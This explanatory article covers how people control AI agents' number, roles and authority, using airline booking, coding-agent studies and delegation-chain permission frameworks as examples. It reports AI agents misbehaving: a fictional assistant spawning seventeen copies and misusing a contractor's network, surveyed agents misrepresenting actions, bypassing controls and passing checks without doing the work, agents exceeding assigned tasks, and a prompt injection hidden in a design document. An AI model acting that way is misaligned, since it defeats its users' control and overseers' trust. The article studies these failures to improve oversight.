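# Human control over the number, roles and authority of AI agents

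## What is decided when AI agents are given work and authority

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions, with little or no human approval of each step. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. If someone asks a chatbot about flights to Cancún, it replies with text, and the person decides whether to act on it. An agent asked the same question can search for fares, fill in the passenger's details and pay.

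Lawyers, economists, security engineers and AI researchers all study how people control AI agents, and they share a few terms. An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out. Authority is the recognised power to make decisions that bind others or change something important. An agent's role is the standing set of tasks and powers assigned to it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, stresses that responsibility and authority move with the work, so delegating involves more than dividing a job into parts.

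### Doing a task and deciding it

An AI agent can do all the work of booking a flight while the customer keeps the authority to decide on the purchase. In November 2026 an agent made by Booked AI searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a seat on a major international airline, according to The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*. The customer approved one specific booking at one specific price, and Mastercard's system tied that approval to the payment, so a charge with different details would have failed. Any further purchase would have needed a new approval.

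If the traveller instead says "get me to Cancún for under $1,000 and don't ask", the agent does the same work with the same program, but it now chooses the flight and commits the money. Case's *Travellers hand wallets to AI* reports a Mastercard survey of more than 15,000 consumers in 11 countries, in which one in three international travellers would let an agent spend up to $1,000 without approving each purchase. Mastercard sells payment services for agents, and respondents committed to nothing by saying yes. But in the week of Halloween 2026, agents accounted for only 500 food orders and four rides among the 320 million trips and deliveries Uber handled, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*.

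*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults with some experience of AI about 45 possible uses. Travel was among the areas respondents were most willing to automate. In their written answers, though, many wanted the AI to do much of a task while they kept some involvement or the final say. The two surveys are compatible, since a spending cap also lets people keep some say.

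*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a permission (one specific operation that a policy allows), a grant (the part of the user's authority that passes to the agent, under stated conditions) and an approval (a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step). It also distinguishes all three from the tools an agent has. An agent connected to a payment service can make payments even if it isn't authorized to, and software that checks only for the connection will not detect that a payment is unauthorized.

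### How many, in which roles, with what authority

Putting agents to work raises the questions of how many agents run, which roles they take, and what authority they hold. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, describe a simple division of labour in which developers design agents and users define their purpose. In travel, at least six parties help decide these questions.

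The developer of an AI agent sets its defaults. *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*, in the travel magazine Afar, describes a journalist's use of Google's Gemini agent to look for a flight to Cancún. The agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare, then stopped to ask before buying. A company that deploys an assistant can narrow its role further. Ixigo, a large Indian travel agency, restricts its assistant Tara to certain sources of information and leaves the traveller to pick the flight and pay, according to The Business Times' *Last to board*. Ixigo's co-chief executive said that travellers still want to review the key decisions, and that the limits keep the assistant from doing things it isn't meant to do. Users then add their own instructions and spending limits.

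A user's permission for an agent to act does not bind the vendor. On 11 November 2026 United Airlines changed its terms so that any agent that searches, books or buys on its website or app needs the airline's written permission, even if a person supervises or approves each action. Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* adds that United's contract with passengers now lists bookings by AI agents among those it will cancel without notice. United cited leaked credentials and unintended purchases. Its chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a more commercial reason: "I don't want to create another middleman." Southwest, by contrast, lets customers search its flights through ChatGPT, but they complete the purchase on Southwest's own website, as Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights* explains. The two airlines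 differ on whether outside agents may search their flights, but for now both keep the sale for themselves.

Regulators and legislatures can set rules on the authority of AI agents that apply to everyone. United Airlines argues that an agent that checks a passenger in may break federal rules, because a person has to acknowledge that the bags hold no explosives or other banned items. This argument covers only check-in, and United did not say that the authorities had banned booking by AI. The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly, requiring human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, though a flight-booking assistant would probably not be one of them.

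An agent may properly do only what every party permits, so the strictest party prevails on any given point. A traveller can authorise everything and still have no right to send an agent to United's website. But a party's restriction applies only within its own domain, so the same agent can go to another airline.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop if they must approve an action before it happens. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. Humans are out of the loop if nobody can approve the system's actions or intervene in them.

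The loop metaphor is loose, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace it with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If the process halts, the person is a gate and is in the loop. If it continues but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch and is on the loop. A traveller is a gate if an agent waits for their tap before paying, and a switch if the agent announces that it will buy in ten minutes unless they object, though the two screens might look nearly identical. A widely used scale of automation puts approval and veto on adjacent levels, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind.

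Baum and Laux also sort the switch by when the person acts. A traveller can watch the agent live and cancel. She can read the card statement at the end of the week, which lets her correct next week's purchases but not this week's. Or she can set limits beforehand, such as a maximum fare, and revise them as she sees how the agent behaves. Baum and Laux expect such advance limits to remain workable when agents are too fast and too numerous for anyone to follow. The same person can be a gate for an agent's payments and a switch for its searches.

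A mandatory sign-off does not show that anyone is paying attention. On Baum and Laux's definition, it puts a person in the loop however routine it has become, but they hold that effective oversight also requires the information, capacity and authority to intervene. Developers of agents commonly leave oversight to the customer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that when an agent asks its user for approval, the user also becomes its overseer.

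Close supervision is still usual. In a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that having a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One of them said of the energy industry that "we can incrementally release the human". Such a change can happen one setting at a time, without anyone deciding on it as a whole.

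### Taking authority back

Revocation means taking back delegated authority. The legal part is often easy, because the agent no longer has any right to act for the user once the user withdraws permission. *Delegation Rights* (2026) lists what else must happen for the withdrawal to take effect when an agent works inside a user's online accounts. Revocation should cancel the agent's live credentials and halt its queued actions, and the user should keep the account.

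Even then, revocation does not undo some actions. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking an agent's credential does not cancel a request it has already sent, because only the service that received the request can do that. If the connection timed out, the traveller may not know whether the purchase went through, and blocking a second attempt won't help her find out. She also cannot take back passport details that the agent has given to a third party. A traveller who revokes the credential at noon may still own a nonrefundable ticket ordered at 11:59, perhaps to Lansing, Michigan (airport code LAN) when she wanted Los Angeles (LAX), which is the Afar journalist's example of what can go wrong.

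The legal power to withdraw an agent's authority and the practical power to stop it may also belong to different people. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal, who holds the mandate and can withdraw it, from the owner, who keeps the agent running and can shut it down. When a software company operates an agent for a customer, the customer can withdraw the agent's authority and the company can shut it down. If they disagree or the company is slow to respond, the customer cannot enforce the withdrawal by herself.

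### Why the number of agents is a separate matter

An employer who wants a second clerk must find, train and pay one, but a second copy of an AI agent needs only compute, the hardware and running time that AI systems use. Copies can work in parallel, and an agent can start further agents to help it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a fictional householder who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and enlists other companies' agents, though the householder is never asked how many agents to use. Three months later the FBI calls about unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. Outside fiction, the developers of the Kimi K2.5 model already advertise that it can direct up to 100 sub-agents.

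Even if every agent has the right role and limits, the number of agents still matters. Zhou and Zhang give an example in which a user authorises the purchase of one item and the agent passes the job to two sub-agents, each limited to one item. Both obey, and the user ends up with two items. Similarly, eighteen agents with a limit of $1,000 each can spend $18,000. A shared record prevents this if each agent must reserve part of the total before it buys, with the check and the reservation made in one indivisible step. Whoever sets the shared total is in effect making a decision about the whole group.

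The number of agents matters even when they have no power to buy. In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the analyst Henry Harteveldt said that flight searches cost airlines money and that he thought United wanted to avoid the expense of a surge in searches by bots. One agent looking up fares adds a negligible expense, but millions doing so all day add a substantial one. There is also a limit to how many agents one person can supervise effectively, called the span of control.

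Limits on the number of agents are harder to write than limits on spending, because it isn't obvious what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues ask whether an assistant and its seventeen copies are one agent or eighteen, and conclude that the law needs one kind of identification that ties every action to a human principal and another that tells the agents apart. The first would probably be enough to cap each principal's total compute or spending, without settling how many agents there are. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists caps on population, resources and cumulative spending among the measures open to an organisation that deploys agents. It also describes how such caps could fail if copies that the organisation believes it has switched off keep running and acting in its name.

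*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that banks, airlines and other companies refuse to deal with unregistered AI agents. It concedes that this would not stop anyone from copying a freely downloadable model onto private hardware, but the refusals would reduce what the copy could obtain.

### One or many humans, one or many systems

The practice of sorting these arrangements by number, and of treating them all as delegation, comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. Their classification has four cases, with the humans always named first:

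- Single/single: one traveller and one booking agent.
- Single/multi: one traveller whose agent farms the search out to a dozen others.
- Multi/single: a family, or a company's staff and its finance department, who share one agent and want different things from it.
- Multi/multi: thousands of travellers whose agents compete for the same seats before a holiday.

A company or a ministry counts as a single human if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Critch and Krueger leave open the research question of when an institution is that united.

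In each case they look for three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, such as knowing that the agent will accept two layovers to save $20. Instruction is conveying what the system should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, by shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it. Control overrides the other two. A traveller who freezes her card stops the spending, whatever she typed earlier and however the agent understood it.

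Critch and Krueger doubted that the single/single case would last. Once one person can delegate effectively to one powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, its makers will profit from selling copies, and rivals will try to reproduce it. They call this the multiplicity thesis. The part about copies and rivals has held up well. In late 2026 a traveller can choose among booking agents from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Critch and Krueger did not try to settle whether people will cope. They cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, agreed 14 years after scientists discovered the problem, as a reason for hope. They also cite a reason for worry, the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, which rival firms' trading programs produced together. They advised working on the multi/multi case before it arrives.

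The classification takes the number of humans and systems as given. To learn how that number came about, and the agents' roles and authority with it, one has to look at particular decisions and ask the same things of each. United's ban serves as a trial run:

- Who decided? The airline's management did, for every traveller and every maker of agents that would use its website.
- By what instrument? United used its website terms and its contract with passengers. Elsewhere the instrument may be a statute, a permit, a budget or a line of code.
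- Who can reverse the decision, in law and in practice? United can rewrite its terms whenever it likes. A traveller can only book in person or fly with someone else.
- What did people observe afterwards? Very little as yet. The Wall Street Journal reported that United had detected relatively few bookings by agents, and the airline has not explained how it detects them.

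## A software project and a company that handed coding to agents

AI agents have taken on more work in software than in any other field, and the effects of delegation are unusually easy to trace there because software projects log nearly every change. A coding agent reads a project's files, changes the code, runs it, checks the result and repeats the cycle until it submits the work. In most companies the work becomes a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews and either merges into the shared code or refuses. Two studies from 2026, one of a single operator and one of a company with several hundred engineers, show what happened to the reviewer's power to refuse changes when agents began to write most of the code.

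### One operator and her agents

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. The woman who ran the project, whom they call the operator, had no formal training in software engineering. She could not have built the platform herself, and she could not realistically control the agents that built it by reading the code line by line. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and, where they could, checked her account against six months of project records.

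One agent wrote the code. It had no memory of earlier sessions, so it began each one by re-reading a rulebook, the current task lists and a set of files on recurring procedures. The operator described the feature she wanted, then approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote anything. After the code passed the project's tests, a second agent reviewed it without access to the first agent's conversation. The change then went to staging, a private copy of the platform where the operator could try it out. She could also ask newly started agents for wider audits. For hard decisions, she gave the same brief to models from several companies, without showing any model the others' answers.

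She delegated the writing and most of the technical checking, and kept the decisions with lasting effects. Agents could propose lessons for future sessions, but a lesson became part of the project's standing instructions only if she approved it. Changes entered production, the live system, only after they had been through staging and she had explicitly agreed. These two approvals made her a gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, but only at a few points where she had something definite to judge. The system's architecture and file permissions kept the agents from reaching production data, whether or not she was paying attention on a given day.

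Her difficulty was with things she could not see. She could tell in staging whether a scheduling page worked, but she had to rely on more software to tell whether a backup was usable, and some of that software misled her. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without producing a failure notice. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so if ten of 100 checks never ran and the rest passed, it would have shown 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

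The disruption must have been hard to miss. Ferris and Bonilla do not say how the operator found each of the other faults, but they describe two practices that can expose them. She had fresh agents audit the project for problems that the normal routine had missed. She also told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," and she recreated a known failure to confirm that the matching check caught it.

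Ferris and Bonilla also compared her accumulated checks with four public security references that had not been used to build them, and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. That is respectable for someone without training, though the agents' models may well have already learned those public standards. Coverage also means only that a check exists, and several of this project's checks did not work.

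The faulty backup monitors gave false reassurance, but the repair monitor did more damage because it had the authority to act on its mistake. Extra reviewers and monitors helped, but the operator had to judge what each one had observed, what its result could support, and what it could do without asking her. The reviewing agents and the agent that wrote the code all ran on Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model family, so the reviewers may have shared the coding agent's blind spots. This was one project with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether her routine produced fewer defects than another would have.

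### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company emailed the engineering staff a goal of doubling productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records, obtained on condition of anonymity, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

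One executive chose both the target and the metric for measuring it. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting seats or usage, so nobody set the number of agents. Average monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per active developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The emailed order had little direct effect on output, which rose by about 12% when each developer started using AI and kept rising as that developer used it more. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not meeting the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier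 change, known as reverts, did not rise.

Review changed much more. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many human reviewers. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI reviewer examined about 84%, up from about 19%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment.

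Some of this was deliberate, since late in the period the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. But the measure in the June email counted merged work, so it reflected the speed-up but not the change in who reviewed the code. Careful review had also slowed. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes received that kind of review.

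The stable revert rate is limited evidence of quality, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting a change, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues treat the rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say that reverts and quick fixes miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also cannot say exactly how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase, and other statistical methods give smaller estimates. The company had new code, generous budgets and enthusiastic management, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

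Pull requests are also only a step toward finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with similar developers from a year earlier. Using every generation of AI tool, up to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases by 30%. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

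Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching products. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how readily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would combine only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so at 0.25 extra code adds little to final output without extra human effort. In their model, even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount. Their data leave out software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, so they don't show whether the company with the doubled target released more.

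### How many agents one person can supervise

Span of control, the number of people who report to one manager, is a concept from the study of management. Gallup reports that American managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 a year earlier, though Lab Manager notes that the median is still five or six because a few very large teams raise the average. No such norm exists for AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents a human expert can oversee reliably, without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. They expect the answer to vary with the domain, the goal and the consequences of a mistake.

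Experience with robots suggests that people can take on more machines than they can manage, without anything stopping them. *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising large teams of machines, cites field studies for the US military's research agency DARPA in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the measured workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. Better tools can increase the number a person can manage. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 participants tried an interface for managing several coding agents at once, and with it they ran more agents, finished more tasks and spent less effort keeping track. But some felt that they knew the code less well, and their sense of control did not measurably improve.

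When a person has to review what agents do, the number of agents matters less than the number of actions that need review. A simple formula gives the staff required:

reviewers needed = actions per day × share reviewed × minutes per review ÷ minutes a reviewer has per day

Suppose each agent takes 20 actions a day that could matter, people review half of them, each review takes six minutes, and a reviewer can spend 300 minutes a day reviewing. Ten agents then take 200 actions a day, and reviewing 100 of them takes 600 minutes, which requires two reviewers. These figures are invented, but review work does grow with the number of agents. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the organisation adds agents but keeps two reviewers.

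| Agents | Actions per day | Reviewers needed | Share two reviewers can cover at six minutes each | Time per review if two reviewers still cover half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 5% | 36 seconds |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 3.6 seconds |

The span of control is five agents per reviewer in every row, and the arithmetic works at any scale. But an organisation can go from ten agents to 1,000 in an afternoon, and it cannot find 198 more reviewers that fast. If it adds nobody, either the share of work reviewed or the time per review falls. The software company did some of both. The number of its pull requests with at least one human review still grew roughly 2.4-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and most of the added reviews were approvals without comment. The records do not show how long anyone spent reading.

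*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions and having people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact. If only one action in 100 needs a person, the 1,000 agents need four reviewers instead of 200. But whoever writes the rule that sorts the actions in effect decides the other 19,800, and an error in the rule recurs every day.

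AI reviewers might instead shorten each human review, but the evidence so far is discouraging, at least for experts. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor issues. The developers found more of these but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

### Why a reviewer stops reviewing

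The formula overestimates the reviewers because it treats the last review of the day as being as good as the first. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when someone has to approve one request after another. A tired reviewer may still know that a request deserves a closer look. Automation bias is excessive trust in a machine's output, which leads reviewers to see no need for a closer look, stop forming their own view and so miss errors.

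Claude Code used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

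Fatigue would explain the decline from 17% to 5%, but not why more than four in five testers approved the command early on. Automation bias might explain those early approvals, and so might indifference, since the testers worked in a mock environment and had no files of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own work might do better. There is little research on this question in code review, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists automation bias and fatigue among the effects of AI-written pull requests that still need controlled study.

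Anthropic published the experiment to support a change in its product. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans have by default run in a mode where a classifier, a separate automated check, allows or blocks actions. The classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of those it missed, which would bring the combined total to 943. These results suggest that a person who clicks through requests adds almost no protection beyond the classifier, but they apply only to inattentive reviewers, and Anthropic was testing its own product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

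The tool's developer thus moved users from approving each action to being told about the exceptions. Users can switch back, and an organisation's administrators can lock the setting for everyone or turn the mode off. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

Many users had already made a similar change for themselves. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the permission requests, and three said they read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and 80 of them involved automatic approval. Some of these users faced hundreds of requests per session. Careful reading would not always have helped, because a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever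 code the script contains.

These habits also make approvals a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that learns from past approvals how much to allow would count these as signs of trust and give the agent more authority.

People do say no when the question is worth asking. Claude Code users approved 97% of individual requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. A plan describes what the agent is going to do, comes up once, and is easy to change. The healthcare operator also gave her input at the planning stage. The design of the permission matters too. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system in which "Always Allow" covered only a limited set of actions, such as those within one folder, and participants granted these permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary design.

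### The failures people expect to miss

Even a rested, attentive reviewer can catch only what is visible. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and looked for cases in which an agent handled a delegated task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded cases where the agent was simply unable to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem, and sorted the 6,623 failures they found into 23 types in seven groups.

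| Group | What the agent does | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | Runs on without progress, costs too much or stops too early | 29.0% |
| Adherence failure | Ignores an instruction or departs from an approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Gives a false account of its actions, tools, surroundings or sources | 17.3% |
| Autonomy boundary failure | Exceeds its task or role, bypasses a control, or asks too little or too often | 15.7% |
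| Social norm violation | Flatters, gives in to the user or expresses unwarranted certainty | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | Discloses data to people or systems that should not have it | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes the check without achieving what the user wanted | 1.9% |

These are shares of complaints, and people complain about what they see and what annoys them. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried 294 times to stop itself. To find out what people encounter, Mittal and colleagues gave 73 experienced users five written scenarios each and asked whether they had met such a failure, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious types of failure as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 types), and they rated bypassing a security control as the most serious. Fifteen of 17 raters had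 met an agent that agreed with them too readily, which is visible in its replies, and five of 17 had met one that bypassed a control.

The ratings measure expectations, and only 14 to 17 people judged each type of failure, so they do not show how often people miss these failures. Some people may also have rated a failure as serious partly because it sounded hidden. The autonomy boundary failures, which bear most directly on authority, include several types that people judged both serious and hard to notice, such as taking consequential actions without asking and giving sub-agents excessive powers. Such failures also occur outside ordinary office work. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that agents running on several of its models had acted beyond their assigned tasks during an internal test.

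*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes the related design point that a human in the loop is a solution only if that person can independently see what the agents are doing. An agent's own summary is not enough, since misrepresentation is one of the most common complaints about agents. Several of the experienced users had reached the same conclusion, and one now reads the record of changes before accepting any, instead of trusting the agent's description.

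*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests measuring how much reviewers catch by slipping known errors into the stream of requests and counting how many they stop. The healthcare operator used this method on her automated tests, and Anthropic used it on people. The framework also proposes a maximum load per reviewer, above which the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If the software company had adopted such a rule in June 2025, the number of pull requests could have grown only as fast as its capacity to review them, so the officer who wanted output doubled would have had to find the reviewers first.

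## Rules for passing authority from one agent to another

People who cannot review every action an agent takes can still decide in advance how much authority it gets. This is harder when agents pass work to other agents, because the person who assigned the original task may never learn which agents did the work or what powers they held. In 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind and Huawei, among others, proposed rules to keep such authority limited, traceable and revocable. These rules take effect only if they are adopted by legislators or by the companies that build agents, run online services and maintain the protocols between them.

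### From choosing a delegate to checking the result

Tomašev and colleagues borrow several ideas from the study of human organisations. An authority gradient, a term from aviation, is a gap in rank or experience steep enough to stop people from speaking up. An AI agent may also be reluctant to challenge a request, because its training rewards following instructions. A zone of indifference is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without much thought. For current agents it covers nearly everything their safety training does not rule out, so each agent in a chain may pass a slightly mistaken request on to the next. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous. They also draw on the economics of the firm to argue that when a mistake would be serious, monitoring an agent can cost so much that a human is the cheaper choice.

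Their procedure begins before anyone chooses a delegate.

1. The delegator, who may be a person or an agent, divides the task until someone can check the result of each part. "Research our suppliers" fails this test, while "list these five suppliers' prices, with links" passes it.
2. Agents and people bid for the parts, and the delegator compares their price, speed, record and certificates of skill. Tomašev and colleagues prefer such markets to one central register of agents, which they doubt would scale.
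3. The two sides agree on the delegate's role and limits, how often it reports, what data it may see, and what happens if either side withdraws.
4. The delegator grants permissions. Routine, reversible work can run on standing permissions, but for high-stakes work the delegate gets access only when it needs it, only for that task and, where appropriate, only after a person approves.
5. The delegator monitors the work and can replace the delegate partway through. If a reversible step fails, another agent can take over automatically. If an irreversible, critical step fails, the work stops or goes to a person.
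6. Someone verifies the result before the delegate is paid. This can be the delegator, an outside auditor, a cryptographic proof or a vote among several agents.

If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A checks B's work and B's signed evidence that it checked C's work. B is accountable to A for everything C did. A user can't be expected to audit the fifth agent in a chain, so Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, which are preset points where an agent must either accept responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for new authority.

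No experiment supports the framework as a whole, and its checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt short, predictable, low-stakes tasks from most of the framework. They also worry that only richer users would pay for careful checking, so they call for a minimum standard for everyone. The protocols that agents already use provide only parts of the framework. MCP, which connects models to tools, gives an agent either full access to a tool or none, with no built-in read-only option. AP2, a payment protocol, comes closer, because a user's signed mandate can cap what an agent spends.

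### What a grant of authority can contain

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, deal with what happens once a delegator has chosen a delegate. They distinguish six types of delegation. The broadest is full delegation, in which the agent acts with all of the user's authority. The others limit it:

- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources, such as editing proposals but not budgets.
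- Conditional delegation holds only in stated circumstances. An employee might let an agent read her email only while it runs inside the company network.
- Depth-bounded delegation sets how many times the agent's authority can pass further down. A limit of K = 0 allows no sub-agents, and K = 1 allows one level of them.
- Temporal delegation expires.
- Group delegation takes effect only when enough people approve it, such as two out of three managers.

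Authority must not grow as it passes down a chain of agents, a rule known as attenuation. A person must not give an agent more authority than she has, and the agent must not give a sub-agent more than it received. Tomašev and colleagues would also limit each sub-agent to the authority its part of the task requires, so that an attacker who takes over one sub-agent gains little.

To enforce attenuation, software has to determine which of two grants is smaller. This is easy for budgets and dates, but it is less clear whether permission to edit a contract is smaller than permission to email the supplier. Ibrahim and Li leave such orderings to the designers in each field.

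Ibrahim and Li's system keeps a live map of who has delegated to whom and consults it at every request. An agent may open a document only if an unbroken chain of valid grants leads back to a person who may open it herself, and the agent's current session belongs to the part of the organisation that holds the document. Ibrahim and Li prove that every access the system allows an agent meets both conditions. These conditions limit a sub-agent to what the person at the top of the chain may do, but not to what its parent agent may do, so designers have to add that limit.

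Unlike human reviewers, permission checks can run fast enough to keep up with agents. On artificial data with up to about 786,000 recorded relations, adding agents to the map roughly doubled the average time per check in the largest tests, but the median time stayed below seven milliseconds.

The checks also help when an agent has been misled. In one of Ibrahim and Li's examples, someone hides an instruction in a design document that tells any agent reading it to push the project's code to production. The agent that reads the document holds only a grant to read, so the system refuses if it tries to push the code. The instruction might still distort the agent's account of the document, and the protection depends on every attempt passing through the checkpoint.

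### A purchasing agent and its sub-agent

Suppose an office manager is allowed to spend $10,000 on furniture and gives a purchasing agent the job. The purchasing agent then gives part of the job to an ordering agent.

| Term | Manager's grant to the purchasing agent | Purchasing agent's grant to the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10,000 | $3,000, set aside from the $10,000 |
| Approved suppliers | Alder, Birch and Cedar | Birch |
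| Expiry | 31 March | 15 March |
| Further delegation | One level | None |

On 10 March the ordering agent tries to buy chairs from Birch for $2,400. The order is within the ordering agent's grant, which is within the purchasing agent's grant. The purchasing agent's grant comes from a manager who may spend the money, and both grants are still valid. The order goes through and leaves the ordering agent $600.

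The ordering agent then asks a third agent to buy lamps from Birch for $200. The price, supplier and date are acceptable, but the third agent would be a second-level sub-agent, so the system refuses. The ordering agent can still buy the lamps itself. The system would also refuse if the purchasing agent tried to let a sub-agent buy from Dogwood or keep buying until 30 April, because it has neither power to give.

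On 12 March the manager withdraws her grant to the purchasing agent. The ordering agent's own grant still has three days and $600 left, but no chain now connects it to a person with authority to spend. Both agents will fail the next check, and the manager doesn't even have to know that the ordering agent exists. Ibrahim and Li prove that revocation works this way unless another manager has separately authorised the ordering agent, in which case it could carry on under that second grant. The chairs are still on their way, because the order went out before the revocation.

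The result might differ if the ordering agent carried a digital token listing its powers and Birch's website checked only that token. The token could keep working until 15 March unless someone cancelled it. Tomašev and colleagues, who favour tokens that each agent in a chain can restrict further, therefore want the system to cancel every token in a chain automatically when it detects suspicious behaviour.

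Either design needs a separate mechanism to enforce the budget. Ibrahim and Li's map has no general way to count, so the $10,000 limit holds only if the agents reserve money through a shared record like the one Zhou and Zhang describe.

### Identifying agents

A system must be able to recognise an agent to refuse it or revoke its grant of authority. Holding someone responsible also requires linking the agent to a person or company, because an AI agent is not a legal entity and nobody can sue it.

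*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID would include a unique identifier and information such as the system's documentation, its past incidents, and links to the agents that started the instance and any it has started. Similar schemes exist for physical goods. An aircraft's tail number leads to its maintenance history, and serial numbers help manufacturers recall faulty products.

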